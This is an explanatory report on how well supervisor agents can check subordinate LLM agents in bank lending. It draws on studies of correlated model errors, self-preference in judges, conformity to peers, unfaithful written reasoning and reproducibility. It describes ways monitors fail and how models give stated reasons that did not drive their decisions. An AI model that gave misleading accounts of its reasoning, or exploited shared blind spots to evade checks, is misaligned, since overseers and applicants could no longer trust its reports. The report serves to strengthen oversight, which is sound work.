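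*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes examples from a forecasting test. In one, agents that criticised each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents seeking a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. In a third, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast because the later agents did not check whether the evidence they received had any substance. These are individual cases and do not show how often such errors occur.

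The lender can reduce conformity bias by having each agent submit its figures before it sees the other agents' figures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly recommends preserving disagreements and checking the evidence behind them. The supervisor should receive the original reports as well as any agreed version, so it can still find any figure an agent later dropped.

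### Blocking everything downstream of a failure

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a way to stop one unsound agent from affecting others. They represent a bank's agents as a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow runs from each agent to every agent that uses its output, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. If an agent fails its validation tests, the software blocks it and every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

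In one simulation of a bank with 17 agents, a single agent was made to fail. The software blocked the six agents downstream of it, as its rule requires, and left the other ten running. This shows that the code applies the rule correctly, but not that a bank using it would make fewer bad loans.

In the $400,000 example, a failed test of the exposure estimator would block the supervisor and the agent that drafts the recommendation, while the risk checker could continue. If the failure were in an agent that extracts figures for the other agents, all lending through the system would stop. That may be the right response, but the bank would need staff who can process applications in the meantime. The bank also has to record every dependency, because the software cannot block an agent if its dependence on the failed agent was never recorded.

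When a supervisor sends a report back to the exposure estimator, information flows in both directions, which creates a loop in the graph. Narayanan and Nagaraj discuss hidden loops as a practical problem for their method. A lender could treat each return as a new version of the report, so that the arrows always run from earlier versions to later ones.

The method tracks whether each agent has passed its tests and does not look for errors in individual files, so an exposure estimator could miss the affiliate on this loan and remain approved. But a lender could draw a similar graph for a single file, with an arrow from each figure to every result that uses it. If the exposure total changed from $1.3 million to $1.6 million, the software would follow the arrows, rerun the limit test and have the agent redraft the recommendation. The borrower's rating and coverage ratio could stay the same, because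 neither depends on the total. To do this, the system would have to store which version of each figure every agent used.

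## Is the supervisor an independent check if it shares a model or data with its subordinates?

A supervisor that shares a model or data with its subordinates is usually only partly independent of them. It is independent to the extent that it catches the faults they miss, and a separate role or prompt does not guarantee that. Two agents can make the same errors because they share a model, data or instructions, or because one defers to the other. The experiments described here measured this on general questions, chatbot answers, code and résumés, but not on loan files.

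### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of faulty files. If their misses are independent, both miss p × p of them. If their misses are correlated, the overlap is larger. The correlation r is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checkers always miss the same files:

r = (share that both miss − p²) ÷ p(1 − p)

Rearranging gives the share of faults that gets past both:

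Both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, both miss 4% when the correlation between their misses (r) is 0, and 12% when r = 0.5. The second checker catches 80% of all faults in either case, but the lender added it to find the faults that the first checker misses, and at r = 0.5 it catches only 40% of those.

A lender can estimate r from files whose faults it already knows. If each checker misses 20 files out of 100, and 12 of those files are the same for both, the estimate is 0.5. With a sample this small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7.

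In the $400,000 example, the two agents used different earnings figures, which gave the supervisor a reason to look further. Suppose instead that one faulty extraction gives both agents earnings of $310,000. Both calculate a coverage ratio of 1.41 and pass the loan, and the supervisor finds no difference when it compares their inputs. The agents would have agreed whether the figure was right or wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that it is right. If the supervisor calculates the ratio itself from the same extracted figure, it will also get 1.41.

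### The same model

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that dataset, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. Accurate models also shared more of their errors with each other.

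A reviewer that would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

The third test is the most like credit approval, because it involved judging a person's documents against requirements. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a researcher was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model would seem to have rated it too highly.

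In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, against 51% for Llama). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The researchers say they have not established the cause of this correlation.

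Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

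Effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The test deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable.

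More recent models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20.

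The table applies some of these correlations to two checkers that each miss 20% of faults. It uses the 185 faulty files per 1,000 from the earlier four-step calculation.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Faults both miss | Faulty files that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 4.0% | 7 |
| 0.39 | Kohli's nine judges | 10.2% | 19 |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok in Hossain and colleagues | 13.0% | 24 |
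| 1 | Identical errors | 20.0% | 37 |

These are illustrations, because the experiments counted every wrong verdict, whereas a lender mainly wants to know about missed faults.

Errors in the answer key could also account for some of the 0.56 correlation. When the key is wrong, accurate judges are all marked wrong together. If judges are marked wrong on 8% of the pairs, key errors on 4% of the pairs would produce a correlation of about 0.48, even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few more shared ones would have little effect.

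### Does a model favor its own work?

A supervisor might also approve a report because its own model wrote it, a tendency called self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on criteria that ordinary code can verify. Twelve models judged whether computer programs, including their own, would pass a series of tests. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts. But among programs that failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass one it had written as one written by an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, most models showed a small self-preference, but it was statistically significant for only two.

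Some of a model's apparent favoritism toward its own answers may come from the difficulty of the questions. A model's wrong answers are mostly on questions it finds hard, which it will also find hard to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two effects by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being the better one. Subtracting the chance it gave other models' inferior answers left only 6.8 percentage points. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, 51% of the examples remained statistically significant.

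A lender might reduce favoritism by hiding from the supervisor which agent wrote a report. That would not help if the supervisor and its subordinate misread a complicated set of accounts in the same way.

### The same data and instructions

Shared data can lead agents to make the same errors even if they run on completely different models. Suppose two agents each miss 20% of faults, and half of those misses come from bad data that both receive. Even if their other misses are independent, 11.1% of faults get past both agents. The correlation between their misses is then 0.44, similar to the correlations measured between leading models.

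In the earlier test with altered company filings, checks against the altered text caught fewer than half as many errors as checks against the originals. A more capable supervisor would have the same difficulty if it received only the altered text. Text in applicants' documents can influence every agent that reads it.

The effect of shared instructions is harder to assess. Hossain and colleagues ran five models as judges with two styles of prompt, one asking for the better answer directly and the other asking for a score for each answer first. Judges with the same style of prompt had no more errors in common than judges with different styles. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, tested 21 combinations of model and prompt. The average error correlation was 0.53 between combinations from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. The paper concludes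 that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the model family.

These results suggest that rewording the supervisor's prompt will not make it much more independent. The prompts differed in how they requested a verdict but gave the judges the same rules to apply, so the results don't show that shared instructions are harmless. If a lender instructs both the exposure estimator and the supervisor to add up "outstanding loans", both may leave out the affiliate's unused $300,000 credit line, whichever models they use. A person has to compare the prompts with the lending policy to find such a mistake.

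### A supervisor that gives way

A supervisor may reach the right answer and then abandon it after reading the other agents' reports. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer 2,500 questions alone, then answer again after reading the answers of six simulated colleagues.

| Colleagues' answers | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
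|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with the right answer most common | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

Unanimous colleagues were therefore better at misleading a model than at correcting one. The questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of the gap. The colleagues also gave no reasons, so their disagreement was the only evidence a model had of its mistake.

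The four models varied widely. When all the other agents were wrong, Gemma 2 9B changed 18.4% of its right answers and Qwen2.5 7B changed 95.5%. A lender therefore can't assume from one model's results that a supervisor using a different model will keep its right answers when other agents disagree.

Colleagues' confidence and rank also affected the models' answers. The models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six colleagues said they were unsure and 34.9% when all six committed to answers that were split between right and wrong. Giving one member of a mixed group a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers the models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. A supervisor might give too much weight to a report from an agent called "senior credit analyst", and a lender can avoid this by using plain labels.

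Models also tend to adopt a wrong answer more often when it comes from their own group than from another. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven others had all given. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when the others had no group label, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. The groups included model families, humans and AI systems, and arbitrary teams called Blue and Green. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the unlabelled figure to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the labels.

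Both experiments used groups of six or seven, and a supervisor with two subordinates may face less pressure. They also used small or open models, and stronger models may behave differently.

### Using a different model family

The most obvious remedy is to run the supervisor on a model from another company. The lower correlation across model families in *SynthAVE* supports this, as does the effect of a shared company or architecture in the two question datasets. Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

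The case for using another company's model as the supervisor is weaker for today's leading models. In Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Google Gemini models. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in 130 earlier models. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Models from different companies may also share an origin. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that one Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.

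Pairing a strong model with a weak one produced the least overlap, with a correlation of only 0.07. But this does not make the weak model a good supervisor. When two judges have different error rates, p and q, the formula becomes:

Both wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The leading models were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the small open ones on 34%. Two leading models from different companies would therefore both be wrong on about 5.3% of pairs, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8%. Compared with a second leading model, a small supervisor would catch slightly more of the leading model's errors but raise many more false alarms, objecting to about a third of its correct choices.

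In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, compare agents to loans. A bank with many unrelated loans is safer than one with a few, because the loans are unlikely to fail together. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents built on one model should not count as diversified, since a fault in the model can affect all of them at once.

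Suppose ten agents each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year whether or not they share a model. If their failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail in the same year is only 0.4%. If one shared fault causes all the failures, all ten agents fail together, and the chance of losing $1 million in a year is 1%.

The argument depends on failures having a correlation close to 1, which Nagaraj and Lee assume in a model with illustrative numbers. Measured correlations for everyday errors are lower. For example, Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. A second agent on the same model can therefore catch some ordinary mistakes. A correlation close to 1 is a more reasonable assumption for a defect in the model itself,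 such as an update that makes every agent misread negative numbers in brackets as positive. A lender should not count on a supervisor that runs on the updated model to catch that error.

Giving the supervisor a different model also leaves other shared parts in place. Nagaraj and Lee recommend listing the base model, prompt templates, tool definitions and reference documents as shared dependencies, and independently reviewing any change to them. They also show that agents without a common model can still fail together if they defer to each other more under stress.

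### Forming a view before reading the reports

A lender can have the supervisor assess the file before it sees the other agents' conclusions. In the $400,000 example, the supervisor would calculate a ratio of 1.18 from the audited accounts and then open a report that gives 1.41. The difference would give it a reason to question the report, which it might not have had if it had read the report first.

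However, the models in Qu and colleagues' experiment also answered first, and that was not enough to stop them from changing their answers, even with their original answers still visible to them. The experiment can't show whether answering first helped, because it had no comparison group that read the other models' answers before answering.

The software should store the supervisor's first result where the supervisor cannot change it, and use ordinary code to compare that result with the subordinates' reports. The supervisor may have a good reason to revise its result, such as a later set of audited accounts, but the software can require it to cite the evidence or escalate the file. The other agents' disagreement alone would not count as evidence.

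This form of review takes more work because the supervisor has to repeat part of what its subordinates did. A lender could limit the repetition to the few figures that determine the policy test results. The review still won't catch errors in shared data, because a supervisor that forms its own view from the same faulty extraction will also arrive at 1.41.

### Giving the supervisor its own data

Giving the supervisor separate access to data addresses that problem directly. The supervisor could read the audited accounts itself, or get them from the auditor or a public register, and take the group's debts from the lender's loan system. In the calculation above, where shared data caused half of each agent's misses, 11.1% of faults got past both agents. If the supervisor still missed 20% of faults overall, but its own data made its misses independent of the other agent's, only 4% would get past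 both.

The improvement will be smaller if the sources are less independent than they look. Two databases may copy the same upload, and management accounts and a sales forecast may both depend on the owner's estimate of next month's orders. Two agents that read the same scanned page may also misread the same blurred figure, particularly if they run on the same model. The lender needs to trace each figure back to whoever first produced it.

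Giving the supervisor its own access to data also creates more disagreements to resolve, some of them harmless. For example, the supervisor's figures may be more recent than the subordinate's or follow a different accounting convention. Which disagreements need human review depends on the rules for reconciling sources.

### Having the agents debate

In a debate, agents defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments before one of them, or a separate judge, decides. This could help a supervisor with a question of judgement, such as whether a borrower depends too heavily on one customer. One agent might cite a long contract with that customer, and another might point out that the customer can cancel it at a month's notice.

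Agents that debate may converge on the wrong answer. Qu and colleagues did not test a debate, but their figures show how this could happen. Suppose a supervisor and a group of subordinates who all agree are each wrong on 20% of files, and their errors are independent. The supervisor would be right and the group wrong on 16% of files, and the reverse on another 16%. If the supervisor read the group's answers and changed its own at the rates found in the experiment, it would go from right to wrong on 10.1% of all files and from wrong to right on 8.2%, so its accuracy would fall by almost two percentage points. Good arguments might reverse this result by giving a mistaken agent a reason to change its mind, but persuasive bad arguments could make it worse.

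Mixing model families may not prevent models in a debate from adopting a wrong answer either. Soffer and colleagues found that when a majority from the model's own group gave a wrong answer, adding one correct answer from another group raised the share of trials in which the model adopted the wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%. The added answer seemed to increase the model's bias toward its own group. Removing the group labels and asking for step-by-step reasoning would probably reduce this effect.

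Debate is least useful when the agents share bad data, because they may have nothing to disagree about. It is also unnecessary for the coverage ratio, since the lender's policy should state which accounts to use.

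## Can a supervisor verify the reasoning behind a recommendation?

A supervisor can partly judge from a report whether the argument supports the conclusion, but not whether the argument produced it, because an agent can decide for one reason and write down another. For example, a sound argument about low coverage may have had no influence on the verdict. To find out, someone has to change the inputs and run the agent again. Reconstructing the decision months later is a separate problem that depends on what the lender stored at the time.

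### Does the argument support the conclusion?

Suppose the risk checker recommends refusing the $400,000 loan because its coverage ratio is 1.18 and the minimum is 1.25. A supervisor can confirm both numbers with fixed checks and see that the conclusion follows. It is harder for the supervisor to notice what the checker left out, in this case that the loan also breaches the exposure limit.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations that omit a reason for refusal, under seven sets of rules, including those for US public housing, food assistance and student aid. Ordinary code made each decision, and 20 language models explained the refusals. In one case, a family's assets exceeded the $100,000 limit for public housing, and the family also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, mentioned only the assets. Its explanation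 was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar shows that an explanation can help an applicant reverse a refusal only if it cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. Three language models then rated a sample of the explanations. Asked whether the reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, but those scores barely separated the explanations that could help from those that could not (ROC-AUC of 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5). When the models were asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

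A lender should have its supervisor check whether the loan would pass if the borrower fixed exactly the problems the report cites. If the policy tests are in code, a script can do this by changing the cited figures and rerunning the tests.

The agent that writes the report can also explain a refusal better if it is asked for every rule behind it. This request raised the share of adequate explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had been below 90%. The leading commercial models were already at 92% to 99% without it, although their average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. The tests used benefit and computer-access rules, which are more clear-cut than much of a lending policy.

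### Did the argument produce the conclusion?

An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the decision. The usual test is to change an input and see whether the decision and the explanation change with it. For example, if an agent attributes a refusal to falling sales, a tester can give it the same file with rising sales. If the agent still refuses and now cites the owner's inexperience, falling sales may not have caused the first refusal either.

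Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turned this idea into two scores. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, had models match 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers and name the three client details that most influenced each choice. They then altered the clients' details and asked again:

Necessity = share of reruns in which changing one detail changes the decision

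Sufficiency = share of reruns in which keeping only that detail preserves the decision

In 57.6% of the responses, at least one detail the model had not named scored higher on necessity than the weakest of the three it had named. The figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. Part of this may be noise, because each score came from only three reruns and the test compared the best of 15 unnamed details with the worst of three named ones. In a second task, judging how risky a prompt was, the figures were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency, but each prompt contained only three or four risks, so a model could leave out little.

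Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but Arunkumar cites a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that this written reasoning omits hints the model used. Newer results are mixed on whether more reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 left out a detail with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of adviser choices with reasoning switched off and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting. However, Pawar and colleagues found no steady improvement in how well it ranked the details it did name.

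Written reasoning can also include a caution that has no effect on the decision. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) describes 48 reasoning traces from models that had read a passage before making a decision. In 25 of them, the model acknowledged that the evidence was limited, for example because it showed only a correlation, but relied on it anyway. In one trace, the model recommended option B in its reasoning, but the saved answer was A. A fixed check could catch that mismatch by comparing the written recommendation with the saved answer.

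*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that approval rates changed with the past cases a model saw, even though the application and the criteria stayed the same. In one run, labels giving the outcomes of those cases shifted the approval rate by about 37 percentage points. Without labels, past cases that merited approval made the model less likely to approve the new one. An explanation that discusses only the application would miss both effects. Neither experiment was specific to credit.

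### A refusal with two sufficient reasons

Changing a single input can make a faithful explanation look false. Suppose the agent refuses the $400,000 loan and gives low coverage as the only reason. A tester raises the audited earnings from $260,000 to $280,000, which lifts the coverage ratio to 1.27, and the agent still refuses. An agent that applied the coverage and exposure tests correctly would also refuse, because the group's exposure is still $1.6 million. But the tester might wrongly conclude that coverage played no part in the first refusal.

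To tell the two possibilities apart, the tester also has to remove the sister company's $300,000 credit line, which brings the exposure down to $1.3 million.

| Coverage ratio | Total exposure | If the agent applies both tests | If the agent ignores coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | $1.6 million | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1.27 | $1.6 million | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1.18 | $1.3 million | Refuse | Approve |
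| 1.27 | $1.3 million | Approve | Approve |

The verdicts differ only when coverage is low and exposure is within the limit. An agent that refuses credit in all four cases must have another reason, such as a bias against the borrower's industry.

Even if coverage did influence the refusal, the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the exposure limit. A firm that raised its earnings and applied again would still exceed that limit. Official advice on US adverse action notices suggests limiting the number of reasons, and Arunkumar points out that a notice can follow this advice and still omit a reason that will block the next application.

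The number of test runs grows quickly with the number of possible reasons. Four reasons give 16 combinations, and the tester has to run each one several times because the agent's answers vary. The altered file must also be consistent. If the tester changes the earnings in the accounts but not in the tax return, the agent may refuse the loan because the documents conflict. A lender could reserve such tests for a sample of files and for judgements that a language model makes, such as whether the managers are competent. If ordinary code applies the coverage and exposure tests, its log already lists which ones the loan failed.

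### SHAP values and written reasons

When a statistical model estimates the probability of default, software can calculate how much each of the applicant's details contributed to the estimate. The most common method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction and adds the details one at a time. A detail's SHAP value is the average change it makes to the prediction across every possible order.

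Suppose the average prediction is a 4% chance of default. Adding only the applicant's low coverage raises it to 6%, adding only its heavy debt raises it to 5%, and adding both raises it to 10%.

SHAP value of low coverage = ½ × [(6 − 4) + (10 − 5)] = 3.5 points

SHAP value of heavy debt = ½ × [(5 − 4) + (10 − 6)] = 2.5 points

Together they account for the whole 6-point difference from the average.

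SHAP values come from running the model, so they are better evidence of what moved the score than reasons an agent writes afterwards. But they explain only the score. In the $400,000 example, they could explain the 2% probability of default but would not reveal either policy breach. An agent's written reasons can also cover policy and documents, but they may be wrong.

According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), some institutions are trying to combine the two by having language models turn SHAP values into prose for relationship managers and compliance staff. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), Pratama and Tseng built such a system for consumer loans and checked one of its explanations in detail. The applicant earned $92,000 a year, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The scoring model estimated a 94% chance of default. The researchers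 combined SHAP values with those from LIME, which fits a simple model to cases similar to the applicant's, and passed the four largest contributions to Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model.

| Factor | Effect on the score | Effect according to the written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised risk the most | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised risk | Raised risk |
| Business venture | Lowered risk | Raised risk |
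| Income | Lowered risk | Raised risk |
| Age (34) | Lowered risk slightly | Raised risk |

The explanation reversed three of the four effects it described and left out the main one. It mentioned age, which was not among the four factors given to the model as the main drivers. Age is a protected characteristic in US lending, so a refusal notice based on this text could also suggest discrimination. A single case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters can't establish a failure rate, and a current model would probably copy the direction of each effect more reliably.

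Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that would have blocked the text. Every factor the text names must be on the list the model received, the direction given for each factor must match the calculated one, and the largest factor must appear. Ordinary code can run these checks, and this is easiest if the agent fills in each factor and direction as separate fields before it writes any prose. If a check fails, the system can use a fixed template instead.

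These checks assume that the calculated contributions are right, but they may not be. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them differently, and LIME's top factor was eleventh under SHAP. SHAP can also attribute one factor's effect to another. An earlier default ranked 16th of 17 factors, apparently because the loan grade already reflected it. A notice based on the top few values would omit the default even though it had lowered the applicant's grade.

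The researchers also worry that income raised risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. This is less troubling than it sounds, because SHAP compares each applicant with an average, and many earn less than that. Tiwari found that SHAP's overall ranking of factors in the CredWise prototype hardly changed between 2017 and 2018 (correlation 0.996). This is reassuring about the model as a whole, but it doesn't confirm the reasons for any one applicant's score.

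If a language model scores the borrower directly, software can calculate SHAP values for that model too. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) calculates these values and compares the model's own explanation with them. A supervisor could check a subordinate agent's stated reasons the same way.

### What later agents cannot recover

An examiner might ask a lender why it refused a loan six months ago. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, defines a "verifiability gap" as the difference between the evidence the agent's authority requires and the evidence the lender can produce. The lender needs more evidence for an agent that refuses loans than for one that summarises files. Han counts both a faithful explanation and the ability to reproduce the process as evidence, but almost exclusively measures reproducibility.

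Han represents a team of agents as a chain:

C → S₁ → S₂ → … → S_N → Y

C is the case file, S₁ is the output of the first layer of agents, S_N is the output of the last layer, and Y is the decision. Only the first layer sees the file. Mutual information, written I(C;Y), measures how much the decision reveals about the case. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The theorem is:

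I(C;Y) ≤ η₂ × η₃ × … × η_N × I(C;S₁)

Each η is a number between 0 and 1, the largest share of the information about the case that a layer can pass on. The decision can't contain more information about the case than the first layer's reports did, and each later layer may lose some. If those reports contain 1 bit and three later layers each pass on at most 80% of what they receive, the decision contains at most 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 bits.

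The theorem extends a standard result in information theory. An agent that sees only a report can rearrange its contents but can't add facts about the case. If the exposure estimator leaves out the affiliate, no later agent that reads only the estimator's report can put it back, however capable that agent is. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that can open the file or query the ownership database, such as a supervisor with its own data.

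Losing information is not always a fault, since a verdict of "approve" or "refuse" can hold at most one bit and has to discard most of the file. The lender can store what the chain discards, and a second theorem gives the minimum:

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y)

B is the stored record, T is the set of steps that mattered to the decision, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The right-hand side is therefore the uncertainty that remains about those steps once the decision is known. Han notes that reaching this minimum is not enough, because a lender could store a huge log unrelated to the decision.

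### Repeating a verdict without repeating the process

Han's first two studies used 32 invented cases, eight each in credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. Study 1 gave them to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first in all 32 cases. Agreement with the first release then fell to 29 cases, and every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases differed from the first on different cases, so a lender could not tell from the overall agreement rate which past decisions to re-examine.

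Anthropic had also withdrawn temperature, a setting that helps to repeat a decision. It controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at zero the model picks the most probable word each time. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set it. Even on a dated release of Claude Haiku 4.5, where the setting was available, one of 320 runs gave a different verdict. A small Llama model running on Han's own computer gave the same verdict in all 320 runs.

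Study 2 changed only the arrangement of the agents. It compared a one-agent system with a ten-agent system, both using the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature zero. Each system gave the same verdicts on every run, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A lender that reorganises its agents may therefore change its lending policy unintentionally. Some of the difference may come from the roles Han chose, because the ten-agent system included a critic that had to argue against the emerging view. Han does not report which system was right more often.

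Han then let the model's wording vary and lengthened the chain. The repeat rate in the table is the share of a case's five runs that gave its most common verdict, averaged across cases. The differentiation score measures how evenly cases of a given type are spread across the allowed verdicts, from 0 if they all get the same verdict to 1 if they are evenly spread.

| Agents | Repeat rate | Differentiation score |
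|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.367 |
| 40 | 0.875 | 0.086 |
| 50 | 0.850 | 0.086 |

The verdicts became more stable as the number of agents rose from five to forty, partly because the system was giving the same verdict to every case of a given type. With forty agents, it escalated all eight money-laundering cases. The formula gives a score of 0.086 if three of the four case types each get a single verdict and the fourth splits seven to one between two of the three possible verdicts.

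The differentiation score does not measure accuracy, and a system that chose verdicts at random could score close to 1. The score is also unstable with so few cases. For a larger Llama model with forty agents, it was 0.214 with five runs per case and 0.414 with three. Claude Sonnet 5's score started much higher, at 0.749 with one agent, and fell by 68% in the longest chain Han tried with it, so the decline may not be limited to small models.

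Han also tested whether repeated runs produced the same numbers and recommended actions at every stage. The one-agent version of the smaller Llama model passed in 25% of cases, and its longer chains never passed. But the test gets harder to pass as stages are added, because every stage has to match. If each stage had a 90% chance of matching, a chain of ten would pass only 35% of the time. The zero pass rates therefore don't show that individual stages are less consistent in longer chains.

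### The results on real credit applications

In Study 3, Han trained two versions of a simple statistical model, rather than a language model, on FICO's public data about home-equity credit lines. The second version was trained on a third more records than the first. The two ranked 1,937 other applicants almost equally well, with ROC-AUCs of 0.7901 and 0.7899, but gave different verdicts on 23 of them. For one applicant, the first version predicted a risk of 0.5580, just above the 0.55 cut-off for denial. The second predicted 0.5488, which meant a referral to a person.

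A lender that kept only the new version could not reproduce that denial, and an explanation based on the new version would explain a different verdict. With the old version, Han could reproduce the denial and test the reasons for it. Changing any one of three stated factors turned the denial into a referral, as expected if the explanation was faithful. The test was easy to pass, because the applicant was only 0.008 above the cut-off and a small improvement in almost any important factor would have been enough.

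Many lenders rely on another company to keep old versions of the automated systems they use to evaluate applications. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage decisions from 2019 to 2023 in six states. Two systems, owned by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, handled 78% to 90% of the automated evaluations each year. If either company changed its system without preserving the old version, many lenders could simultaneously lose the ability to reproduce their past decisions. The data do not show whether this has happened.

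Study 4 gave 32 of the real applications to chains of language-model agents. The first row of the table shows the verdicts of the old statistical model from Study 3. The model's differentiation score comes from applying Han's formula to those verdicts.

| System | Approve | Refer | Deny | Differentiation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.997 |
| Smaller Llama, 1 agent | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
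| Smaller Llama, 2 agents | 3 | 22 | 7 | 0.739 |
| Smaller Llama, 10 agents | 0 | 13 | 19 | 0.615 |
| Smaller Llama, 50 agents | 0 | 2 | 30 | 0.213 |
| Larger Llama, 1 agent | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Larger Llama, 10 agents | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Larger Llama, 30 agents | 0 | 26 | 6 | 0.439 |
| Larger Llama, 50 agents | 0 | 30 | 2 | 0.213 |

At temperature zero, the smaller model working alone again approved all 32 applications, and it repeated its verdicts and full text exactly every time. A lender that monitored only reproducibility would have given it a perfect score. This result shows that reproducibility doesn't guarantee that a system is assessing each case.

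The evidence that longer chains cause blanket answers is weaker. Single agents already gave them, and differentiation rose sharply when the smaller model got a second agent, then mostly declined as more were added. Adding agents also increased the number of calls and the amount of text, so Han could not isolate the effect of chain length. The applications were real, but the denials used for comparison came from Han's own statistical model, not a lender.

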